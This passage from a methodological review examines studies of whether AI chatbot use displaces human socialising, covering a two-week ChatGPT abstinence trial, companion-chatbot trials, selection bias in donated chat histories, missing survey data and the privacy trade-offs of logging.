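| Completed the follow-up two weeks later | 233 | 209 |
| Also shared their ChatGPT usage records | 172 | 154 |

The researchers asked the control group to abstain for a day instead of carrying on as usual. They hoped this would make the study's purpose harder to guess and keep dropout rates similar across groups.

A Chrome extension blocked 36 AI services. It also checked each participant's recent ChatGPT conversations, including those on phones and in other browsers, and recorded the date of the first message that broke the agreement.

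Participants completed five longer surveys and eleven daily ones. The daily surveys asked about their emotional state, how many people they had interacted with, and how long they had spent socialising and working. Participants rated their loneliness only in the longer surveys. The researchers call the daily surveys experience sampling, but one survey a day is closer to a daily diary.

### A tenth of a standard deviation

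The results compare how much each group changed from before the break, in standard deviations of participants' answers at the start. The approximate intervals are calculated from the reported p-values.

| Outcome | Survey | Difference between groups | Approximate 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | Longer | −0.099 | −0.19 to −0.01 | 0.028 |
| Social support | Longer | 0.104 | 0.02 to 0.19 | 0.015 |
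| Frequency of in-person contact | Longer | 0.183 | 0.03 to 0.34 | 0.019 |
| Satisfaction with social contact | Longer | 0.137 | Just below 0 to 0.28 | 0.053 |
| Number of social interactions | Daily | 0.153 | 0.04 to 0.26 | 0.007 |
| Time socialising | Daily | 0.130 | −0.01 to 0.27 | 0.077 |
| Time working | Daily | −0.045 | −0.20 to 0.11 | 0.576 |

The effect on loneliness is small. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the two-week group would be less lonely than one from the one-day group about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The break had no significant effect on emotional state or broader well-being.

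The average increase in time spent socialising was not significant (p = 0.077), although the paper's abstract describes the increase as significant. The gap between the groups did widen significantly, by 0.024 standard deviations a day (p < 0.001). If the gap averaged 0.130 and widened at that constant rate, it would grow from about zero on the first day to 0.29 on the last. The gap in the number of interactions also widened.

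The daily results depend on a single survey before the break. If a student completed it on the day of a birthday party, her later days would all look like a decline in socialising. Random assignment should spread such days evenly between the groups, but they still make the estimates less precise.

As Dolan notes, the researchers planned their sample to detect an effect of at least 0.3 standard deviations, three times the effect they found for loneliness. Repeated surveys gave them more precision than you would expect from that figure. Even so, if the true effect on loneliness were exactly −0.099, an identical trial would have only about a 60% chance of finding a significant result.

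The loneliness result is close enough to the threshold for significance that the choice of analysis matters. Zhao and colleagues had planned to compare loneliness at the start and end, but their main analysis used all five surveys. They report that the planned method gave estimates of similar size and direction, but those estimates may not have been significant. When they compared just two surveys at the follow-up, the margin of error was about ±0.13, and the range around an estimate of −0.10 with that margin would include zero. They also tested loneliness and emotional state as separate predictions without adjusting for the two chances of a positive result. A simple adjustment would double the p-value for loneliness to 0.056.

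### Who stayed and who abstained

The one-day break did not keep dropout equal. More people left the one-day group, perhaps because they had $5.71 at stake, compared with $80 for the others. If lonelier people were more likely to leave one group than the other, the groups would no longer be comparable. The researchers adjusted for this statistically by assuming that people who left would have answered like similar people who stayed.

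A harsher test, which gives *Lee bounds*, is to trim the group with less dropout until both groups have the same completion rate. Here that means removing 36 of the 263 people who finished in the two-week group. Assuming loneliness follows a bell curve, removing the 36 loneliest would lower the group's average loneliness by about 0.25 standard deviations, and removing the 36 least lonely would raise it by the same amount. The estimated effect could therefore lie anywhere from about −0.35 to +0.15 standard deviations. Both ends are extreme cases, and adjusting for loneliness measured before the break would narrow the range, but unequal dropout could matter more than the ordinary margin of error.

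Almost a fifth of those in the two-week group who finished the study used an AI assistant when they had agreed not to. The researchers kept them in the analysis and compared people by the group they were assigned to, whatever they then did. This method, called *intention-to-treat analysis*, avoids the problem in Hall and colleagues' social media experiment, which left out people who failed to abstain.

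An intention-to-treat estimate gives the effect of asking and paying people to abstain. The effect of abstaining itself may be larger. If people who broke the agreement gained nothing, the effect on those who kept it would be

−0.099 ÷ 0.814 = −0.12.

This probably overcorrects, because someone who went 12 days without AI and then sent a single message on the thirteenth counts as having broken the agreement.

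Any undetected use would instead make the two groups more alike and the estimated effects smaller. The extension could not block phone apps for assistants other than ChatGPT, and the account check would miss questions asked without signing in. The researchers also asked participants whether they had used AI, but admitting it could cost them $80.

The results may not apply to people who would want more than $40 a week to give up their chatbots. Some of them may rely on AI so much that giving it up would change their lives more. Others may value it because they have nobody else to ask. The cook can give up her chatbot for a fairly small payment because she can call her mother instead, but someone without such a relative might lose the help and gain no conversation. If the payment attracted more people like the cook, the trial would overstate how much company an average user would gain.

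### What people reported afterwards

Participants knew they had given up ChatGPT for two weeks, and they reported their own loneliness and socialising, so the results may reflect *demand effects*, in which participants adjust their answers or behaviour to what they think the researchers expect. Someone who believes the study is about AI and isolation might report a brief chat with a neighbour that they would otherwise have forgotten. The one-day group also gave up AI, so its members could have believed the same thing, but they had much less reason to look for changes in their lives.

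Participants did not report feeling significantly happier or more satisfied, which is some evidence against a general wish to please the researchers. But their answers could still reflect a narrower expectation that people who give up AI will see more of their friends.

The follow-up allows a partial check because it includes both self-reports and logs of AI use. Two weeks after the break ended, the two-week group reported spending 0.434 standard deviations less time with AI than the one-day group (p < 0.001). But among participants who shared their ChatGPT records, the groups did not differ significantly in logged minutes (p = 0.800), messages or sessions. The two-week group averaged 67.6 fewer minutes on ChatGPT in the two weeks after the break than in the two weeks before it, or about five fewer minutes a day, but a drop within one group doesn't show that the break caused it.

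The estimate from the logs is too imprecise to show that participants misreported their use. On a logarithmic scale, the difference in minutes was −0.114, with an interval from about −1.0 to 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, the two-week group could have used ChatGPT anywhere from about a third as much as the one-day group to more than twice as much. The logs also covered only ChatGPT and only the 326 people who chose to share them, while 442 people answered the survey. A participant who stopped using Gemini would truthfully report less AI use without any change in their ChatGPT log.

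At the follow-up, the two-week group was still less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.164 standard deviations (p = 0.016). If its members were using AI as much as before, their chatbot use at that point cannot explain the difference. They may have kept up new habits, as the cook would if she kept phoning her mother for recipes. Or they may have felt proud of completing the break, which could make their answers to other questions more positive. They did report feeling more competent and more in control of their lives than the one-day group, but these differences were not significant at the end of the break, when pride in finishing should have been strongest.

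### Fifteen freed minutes

Could people have socialised more simply because they had more time? That would be time displacement, while asking a colleague a question that would have gone to ChatGPT would reverse functional displacement. To compare the two, researchers need to know how many minutes people gained with others. Zhao and colleagues give the gain in standard deviations, so the minutes depend on how much socialising varied between participants:

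minutes gained = difference in standard deviations × standard deviation in minutes

| If the standard deviation of daily socialising was | Average gain over the two weeks | Gain on the last day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 8 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 2 hours | 16 minutes | 34 minutes |
| 3 hours | 23 minutes | 51 minutes |

Everyone in the study reported using ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, so giving it up could have freed enough time for the average gain if the standard deviation was below about two hours, and for larger gains among heavy users. But people still had to do the same tasks, so not all of that time was free. According to the efficiency account, taking away AI should leave them with less time for friends.

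The lack of a significant change in working time does not rule out a substantial loss of efficiency. If working time varied by four hours, the interval for the change would run from 49 fewer minutes a day to 27 more. The daily surveys also did not cover sleep, television, housework or web searches, so they can't be used to calculate substitution coefficients or tell where the extra time with people came from. A full day reconstruction on a few of the days would have helped.

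If freed minutes were the main cause, people who had used AI for longer each day should have benefited more. Loneliness showed no such pattern (0.002, p = 0.965), but it fell more among people with older ChatGPT accounts (−0.109, p = 0.021). The researchers suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over time. This fits functional displacement, since someone who has relied on a chatbot for two years may have stopped asking other people.

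The evidence on daily use is weaker than it looks. Participants reported their own minutes, and random errors in those reports would hide a real pattern. The interval for how the effect changes with each standard deviation of daily use runs from about −0.09 to 0.09. Since the average effect is −0.099, people whose use was one standard deviation above average could have benefited almost twice as much as average users or hardly at all. Early adopters may also differ from later ones in ways unrelated to routine.

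The slow growth of the gap is another clue, but it could fit both explanations. A ban frees time on its first day, while it may take a week before people have needed enough advice to start asking colleagues again. But people with more free time also need a few days to arrange dinner with a friend. And if the one-day group gave up AI at the start of the period, the groups should have been alike that day under either explanation.

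At the end, the researchers asked the two-week group how their social interactions had changed. About 42 per cent described an improvement, about as many described little or no change, and 8.8 per cent described worse or mixed interactions. About 20 people (7.7 per cent) mentioned turning to others for something they would otherwise have asked AI, such as asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues. Slightly more (9.2 per cent) mentioned more free time or fewer distractions, and 8.5 per cent said they felt more present in conversations.

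These answers show that functional displacement happens, but the people who described it are unlikely to account for the whole result. If only those 7.7 per cent had become less lonely, their loneliness would have had to fall by about 1.3 standard deviations each to produce the average effect. Other participants may have asked people for help without mentioning it, or benefited from having more free time.

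In an exploratory analysis, the researchers tested whether social life one week into the break explained loneliness at the end. The estimated reduction in loneliness was 0.025 standard deviations through time spent socialising and 0.054 through satisfaction with social contact. This analysis has a better time order than the Character.AI follow-up, because it measured social life before the final loneliness rating and adjusted for where people started. But the researchers only assigned people to give up AI, not to socialise. Someone who happened to make a new friend that week could have socialised more, enjoyed it more and felt less lonely for reasons unrelated to the ban.

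### Giving people a chatbot

In 2025, a team from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a four-week trial with 981 people, who sent more than 300,000 messages, or about 11 per person a day. The team randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so it could not compare chatbot use with going without. The team detected no significant effects of the conditions it assigned.

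AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* reports that participants who used the chatbot more felt lonelier and more dependent on it. Although the trial was randomised, this link is observational because participants decided how long to chat. Cathy Fang, one of the researchers, told AI Frontiers that it was still unclear whether loneliness increased use or the reverse.

Comparing chatbot use with another activity can isolate the chatbot's effect. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or to play word games such as Wordle. Both groups were asked to do this for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Participants took time-stamped screenshots at the start and end of each session, and Guingrich checked every one. On average, both groups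 completed their task on 6.6 days a week.

Chatting with Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness or social health, a measure of how people feel about their relationships and sense of belonging. After one week, people who chatted with Replika wanted company and support more than those who played word games (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale). They still did after two weeks, but the difference had disappeared by day 21.

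This is weak evidence that companion chatbots have no effect. The analysis included only the 155 people who finished and left out the 28 who did not. With about 78 people in each group, the trial had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations, more than four times the effect on loneliness in the deactivation experiment. Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike thought it had helped their relationships more, but they did not show larger changes on the separate measure of social health.

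The trial also provides little evidence about time displacement, because it compared ten minutes with Replika to ten minutes of Wordle. If both displaced ten minutes with friends, that would not show up as a difference between the groups. Word games are therefore a good comparison for studying the effect of conversation, but not for studying the effect of the time it takes up.

A much larger French trial, described in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), asked one group to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the control group carried on as usual. The AI group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed, and ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the trial included 12,365 adults and that the AI group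 spent less time with friends and family in person, even though they rated the conversations as pleasant.

According to the trial's analysis plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), the outcomes directly relevant to displacement included how many lunches and dinners participants had eaten alone in the past seven days and how often they had met friends or relatives from outside the household. Participants reported these counts themselves, and they are probably easier to recall than hours of socialising. The plan set out two opposing predictions: AI conversations might improve people's relationships by helping them cope, or they might replace human contact. The team expected 8,000 people to finish the trial, enough to detect an effect as small as 0.06 standard deviations.

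The study had no usage logs, however. According to the registry entry, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), both groups kept a private count of the days on which they talked to AI about personal matters, and the researchers never saw the conversations. The instruction could also have affected people in ways that had little to do with AI. Someone who describes their worries every evening may feel worse whether they type them to a chatbot or write them in a notebook. Louis Fréget told Osmonbekov that AI conversations may in some cases prolong rumination and leave people less inclined to go out. Such conversations would reduce social contact by changing people's mood, even if they took only a few minutes.

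Researchers at the University of British Columbia randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text another student they did not know, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that only the students who texted another person became less lonely, and that the chatbot did no better than the journal. This trial comes closest to testing what people lose when a chatbot replaces another person. Someone who uses a chatbot instead of texting a classmate may miss a chance to feel less lonely, but may lose little if she would otherwise have written in a diary.

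The chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners, according to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). But students were more likely to respond with empathy to a person, and the researchers suggest that caring for someone else may help relieve loneliness. Students who had texted a person were also the most likely to keep doing so after the study ended.

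## Who takes part, what goes missing and how observation changes behaviour

Random assignment makes groups comparable only if people take part and keep answering, as the unequal dropout in the deactivation experiment showed. Studies that combine logs with repeated surveys are especially likely to lose people because participants need a suitable phone or browser, have to hand over private records, and must answer questions for days while an app records their activity.

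### From invitation to analysis

Samples shrink quickly when researchers ask for chatbot histories. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed Character.AI users and offered them an extra $20 for their chats. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, worked with ChatGPT users on Prolific who had donated their chat histories to an earlier study, and also asked them for a list of the studies they had completed on the site.

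| Stage | Character.AI study | Prolific study |
|---|---|---|
| Entered the study | 2,836 | 4,600 |
| Met the requirements | 1,417 | 2,884 |
| Completed the survey | 1,131 | Not given separately |
| Gave a chat history | 237 | 767 |
| Also gave Prolific records | Not requested | 425 |
| Had usable records | Not given separately | 408 |

About one in six eligible people donated their chats in the first study, and just over one in four in the second. Some of the missing donations were probably due to technical difficulties. To donate Character.AI chats, people had to install a Chrome extension and download files, so Zhang and colleagues expect that their donors had better digital skills than other users.

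Phone logging reduces the sample further. *Never miss a beep* (Reiter and Schoedel, 2023) combined phone logs with survey prompts in Germany, and participants had to be the only user of an Android phone. The researchers recruited 850 people but analysed 592, after removing those who left early, had technical problems or answered hardly any prompts. If a chatbot study lost people at the same rates, 1,000 eligible Android users would yield about 266 chat histories, and about 185 of those people would also have usable logs and surveys. This estimate doesn't account for people who refuse to install the logging app.

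Data also go missing after people join. In *ScreenLife Capture*, Yee, Yu and colleagues (2022) took a screenshot every five seconds for two weeks on the Android phones of 20 students in Singapore. Participants could pause the recording, and some paused it for banking or, in one case, an argument with a girlfriend. Others switched to a laptop for things they wanted to keep private.

A gap in a log can mean that someone put the phone down, paused the recording, withdrew a permission or ran out of battery. Suppose a student pauses the log for 40 minutes to ask a chatbot about a fight with her partner. If researchers treat the gap as zero use, they will record a bad evening with no chatbot use. In *How we browse*, Lut, Wang and colleagues (2021) used a browser extension that sent a signal every five minutes while the browser was open and online. With a similar signal from a phone, researchers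 could mark the 40 minutes as missing, although they still wouldn't know what she did.

### Who donates a chat history

The Character.AI study contradicts itself on whether heavier users were more likely to donate. According to the text, which cites a regression table, donors had higher "interaction intensity", a score that combines time spent with chatbots and attachment to them. But in that table, intensity has a coefficient of −0.57 (p < 0.001), so each extra point reduced the odds of donating by about 43 per cent. The table's caption also describes intense users as less likely to donate, so the mistake is probably in the text.

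Both statements could be true if the text describes simple averages, because the regression adjusts for other traits, including how much people confided in chatbots. People who confided more were more likely to donate. If they also used chatbots more intensively, donors could have had higher average intensity even though, among otherwise similar people, more intensive users were less likely to donate. The average intensity scores of donors and non-donors would settle the question. The answer matters because displacement studies need enough heavy users.

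The same table shows that single people were more likely to donate, and people with higher well-being were less likely to (−0.19, p = 0.003). Zhang and colleagues tried to correct for such differences with a *Heckman selection model*, which estimates how likely each person was to donate and uses that estimate to adjust the main results. But their model of donation included only length of use, gender, age and relationship status, and left out intensity, confiding and well-being, all of which predicted donation.

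This kind of correction is also more trustworthy when the donation model includes a factor that affects whether people donate their chats but doesn't affect their well-being. Here, though, every factor in the donation model was also in the well-being model. Researchers can create a factor that affects only donation by randomly offering some people $10 for their chats and others $30.

In the survey data, more intense chatbot use went with higher well-being (0.27, 95 per cent interval 0.19 to 0.35), but in the model based on donated chat histories the estimate was −0.08 (−0.27 to 0.12). The difference may come from who donated their chats, although the second model also used a different measure of companionship.

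Sehgal and colleagues found much smaller differences. The 425 people who gave their Prolific records had a median of 0.252 ChatGPT conversations a day, compared with 0.259 for the 342 who didn't, and the two groups were similar in age, gender, ethnicity and country. But all 767 had already donated a ChatGPT history, so the comparison leaves out the 2,117 eligible people who hadn't. It shows only that, among people who donated their ChatGPT history, those who also gave their Prolific records were similar to those who didn't.

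Larger collections have the same limitation. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) draws on 1,252 donated histories from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, but it leaves out people who mainly use AI through WhatsApp, search engines or Gemini. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) uses the same panel and describes the participants as a convenience sample of people willing to share their histories for pay.

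Privacy protections don't remove people's reluctance to share their chat histories. In the AI-Wrapped study, Fang and colleagues removed personal details before analysis and used an OpenAI service under an agreement that the data would not be kept, but participants still worried about being judged. Those who did share their histories were mostly young and well educated: 72 per cent were under 35, and 67 per cent had at least a bachelor's degree. Fear of judgement is a particular problem for displacement research because the chats people find most embarrassing may be the ones they would otherwise have had with a close friend.

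### Surveys missed when people are busy or upset

Missing surveys don't always bias a study. Reiter and Schoedel give the example of an app that crashes at random, which makes results less precise but doesn't skew them. If older people miss more prompts, researchers can adjust for age. It is harder to correct for missing prompts when people miss them because of the mood they would have recorded, as someone might during an argument with their spouse.

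Suppose the student's mood is 70 out of 100 on calm evenings and 30 on upsetting ones. She uses a chatbot on 20 evenings, 10 of them upsetting, and doesn't use it on another 20, 4 of them upsetting.

| Prompts she answers | Average mood, chatbot evenings | Average mood, other evenings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 50 | 62 | −12 |
| All when calm, half when upset | 56.7 | 65.6 | −8.9 |
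| Only those when calm | 70 | 70 | 0 |

Her missed prompts shrink or hide the association between chatbot use and low mood, whichever caused the other.

Being busy can distort estimates of time use in the same way. Suppose the cook receives ten prompts while out with friends and answers five, then ten while alone at home and answers nine. She was with friends for half the prompts, but only 5 of her 14 answers (36 per cent) come from that time. If she uses her chatbot mostly at home, her answers will also overstate how often she uses it.

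Rintala, Wampers and colleagues (2020) found some evidence for this second problem in *Momentary predictors of compliance in studies using the experience sampling method*, which pooled seven studies of 1,318 people who received ten prompts a day. People were more likely to miss a prompt if, at the previous one, they had been away from home or had found the interruption disturbing. People with more positive moods overall answered more often. But the researchers knew only how people felt at the last prompt they had answered, so they could not detect anything that happened afterwards, such as an argument.

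Phone sensors can record part of what happened when participants missed a prompt. Participants in Reiter and Schoedel's study answered 78.2 per cent of 26,750 prompts, and were somewhat more likely to answer at home and less likely to answer on a train. Given one answered prompt and one missed prompt, the best model identified the answered one about 72 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. That fell to 59 per cent without information about how reliably people had answered earlier prompts, so habit predicted answering much better than the situation did.

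Sun, Rhemtulla and Vazire (2021) report even more reassuring results in *Eavesdropping on Missing Data*. They had 228 university students wear an audio recorder for a week and found very little connection between missed surveys and 46 features captured in the recordings. However, the students were relatively healthy, and a recording may reveal an argument more easily than a lonely, silent evening.

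The bias in Reiter and Schoedel's study may also be larger than it looks. They excluded people who answered less than a fifth of their prompts. A prompt appeared only when someone used their phone. If they didn't use it at all during the time window, the prompt expired and wasn't counted as missed. The study could therefore miss a long dinner with friends, the kind of social contact that displacement researchers want to measure.

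A log can help to correct for missed prompts. If the cook's phone shows when she was out, researchers can count each of her five answers from those times twice and each of her nine answers from home 10/9 times. The weighted answers then represent ten prompts out and ten at home, provided that the outings when she answered were like those when she didn't. Researchers can't do the same for the student, because her phone doesn't record when she was upset.

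### Knowing that someone is watching

People may also change what they do because researchers are observing or questioning them, which is called *reactivity*. *Restoration in Its Natural Context* points out that repeated questions can make people notice feelings they had overlooked. A student who reports her loneliness six times a day might start calling friends, or might dwell on it.

Lut and colleagues examined whether being recorded changed how 31 people, mostly students, browsed over 14 days. They expected participants to be most aware of the recording at the start, so they compared the first week with the second. Browsing time did not change significantly (p = 0.208), and neither did the number of actions or the kinds of sites people visited. Only two participants said they had changed their behaviour to keep information private.

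However, the researchers had no record of how these people browsed before the study. Someone who avoided an embarrassing website for the whole fortnight would show no change from one week to the next. A sample of 31 is also too small to rule out moderate changes.

In interviews, the students in the ScreenLife study said they felt slightly uncomfortable at first, but for several of them the feeling faded, in one case by the fifth or sixth day. One participant used some social media less to avoid looking like an excessive user, and another looked up fewer people online. These changes were small, but they affected the behaviour that people thought would reflect badly on them. Someone ashamed of confiding in a chatbot might likewise stop for two weeks or move to an unlogged device.

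Chatbot researchers have an advantage in testing whether logging changes behaviour, because an exported chat history covers the months before a participant had heard of the study. They could start logging a random half of the participants two weeks before the rest, then collect everyone's chat histories at the end. If the first group sent fewer messages than the second during those two weeks, the logging probably caused the difference. Comparing each person before and after joining would be less convincing, since people might join when they are using chatbots unusually often.

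### When a chatbot answers the survey

A newer problem is that participants can ask a chatbot to answer the questions for them. To measure how often this happens, Sehgal and colleagues matched the start and end times of 712,930 Prolific submissions from 408 people with the same people's ChatGPT messages. Participants messaged ChatGPT during 12,564 of the submissions. Based on these exchanges, an AI model classified 7,100 submissions, or 1.00 per cent of the total, as having an answer that ChatGPT had contributed to.

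| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| People who had ever used ChatGPT for an answer | 68.4% |
| People who did so in at least 2% of their submissions | 13.5% |
| Share of all AI-assisted submissions from the top 5% of people | 64.1% |
| AI-assisted submissions with help on a personal or subjective answer | 55.1% |
| AI-assisted submissions with help on a choice, rating or exact answer | 52.6% |
| AI-assisted submissions that researchers approved for payment | 99.6% |

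Most people had used ChatGPT in a submission at some point, but few did so often. Even the 21 people who accounted for almost two-thirds of the cases used it in only about 5 or 6 per cent of their submissions, by a rough calculation from the published figures. The share of submissions involving ChatGPT did not rise detectably over more than three years.

People report using AI in studies much less often than their logs indicate. When the researchers asked 504 other Prolific workers directly, 11.3 per cent said they had used AI to help with a study. The researchers asked a further 1,996 how many statements on a list were true of them. Only some lists included a statement about using AI, and the difference in average counts between lists with and without it gave an estimate of 14.2 per cent without revealing anyone's answer. In a follow-up, 63.4 per cent of respondents used ChatGPT at least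 weekly. If 68.4 per cent of those weekly users had used it in a study, at least 43 per cent of all workers would have done so. The 43 per cent estimate may be too high, because the chat donors were experienced Prolific workers with long ChatGPT histories, but it is three times the higher survey estimate.

The 1 per cent rate is uncertain. People who often use ChatGPT to answer surveys had a good reason not to donate their histories. Also, 76.5 per cent of the donors used another AI service more than once a month, and the researchers did not collect those records.

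If AI helps with 1 per cent of answers, the average effect on a study's results should be small. In a simulation cited by Sehgal and colleagues, AI help with 10 per cent of answers reduced an effect of 0.40 standard deviations to 0.36. If the reduction were proportional, help with 1 per cent would reduce it to 0.396. But in another simulation, AI answers inflated a result, so whether they shrink or inflate an effect depends on the study.

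Chatbot studies may have a higher rate of AI-assisted survey answers because they recruit heavy users. The odds of AI help roughly doubled with each standard deviation of extra daily ChatGPT use. They were also higher in longer surveys, and a full day reconstruction is long. If a participant asked a chatbot to make up her account of a day, the reconstruction would be false, and the log would count the minutes she spent on it as ordinary chatbot use.

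Researchers who log chatbot use can at least check whether a chatbot was open during a survey. They should not reject every answer that overlaps with a chat, because ChatGPT had not contributed to an answer in more than two-fifths of the overlaps Sehgal and colleagues examined. To find out whether a chatbot contributed, researchers need the text of the chat, which many participants would prefer to keep private.

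### What each privacy choice costs

Decisions about privacy also determine what a study can measure.

| Privacy choice | What it protects | What researchers can no longer learn |
|---|---|---|
| Log only the apps on a list | Use of banking, dating and other unlisted apps | Which unlisted apps lost time to the chatbot |
| Keep only the name of each website | Details in full web addresses | Whether someone sent a message or just opened the page |
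| Analyse chats and keep only a summary | The original messages | Whether the analysis was right |
| Keep the times of messages but not the text | Everything people wrote | Whether they wanted a recipe or comfort |
| Replace names with a general label | Friends and relatives mentioned in chats | Whose help the chatbot may have replaced |
| Ask for no personal details | Participants' identities | Whom the sample represents |

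Logging a short list of apps, such as the 56 in the flow study, is enough to measure social media use but not what chatbots displace on the phone. A logging app could sort every app into a category on the device and upload only the category and duration, such as "finance, 12 minutes". This would hide which bank a person uses but keep the day's total complete. This method would still count time with an assistant inside a messaging app as messaging, and researchers could not correct the error later.

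Processing data on the device has a similar drawback when the original data stay there. If the phone uploads only session totals based on a five-minute limit, researchers can't test a ten-minute limit later. Fang and colleagues kept only an analysis of each person's whole year, so they could say little about when people used chatbots for different purposes. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), a study of 36 students' ChatGPT histories, collected no information about age, gender or degree subject.

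Researchers can require some data from every participant and make the rest optional. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) required participants to donate their conversations but made profile details and uploaded files optional. A displacement study could require only message times and make the text optional. People who refused to share their text would still be included in the analysis of minutes, and researchers could compare their chatbot use with that of people who shared both.

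The wording of a consent form can also affect who takes part. When Sehgal and colleagues asked for Prolific records, the invitation did not mention that they had chosen people who had already donated ChatGPT histories. The consent form allowed them to "connect your responses to prior research records" but did not name those histories. This probably made people with something to hide less likely to refuse, but participants also knew less about what they were agreeing to. Vague wording would be harder to defend in a study that combines logs with data on mood and company, because the combined record reveals much more about someone's life than any one part.

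People mentioned in chats have not agreed to be studied. Yee and colleagues therefore masked faces, names and contact details in their screenshots, including those of participants' friends and relatives. Their software missed too much, so a team member also checked images by hand, at 1,000 to 1,500 an hour. At that speed, checking all 743,498 screenshots from 20 students would take about 500 to 740 hours.

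Text is easier to process automatically. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) describes software that replaced names in donated ChatGPT histories with a general label for a person. But if the cook's brother and her best friend both become "person", researchers can't tell which of them she might otherwise have asked for advice. Software on her phone could replace each name with a relationship, such as "brother" or "friend", before she uploads anything. She would have to enter each relationship herself, because a message about what to cook for Tom doesn't show that he is her brother.
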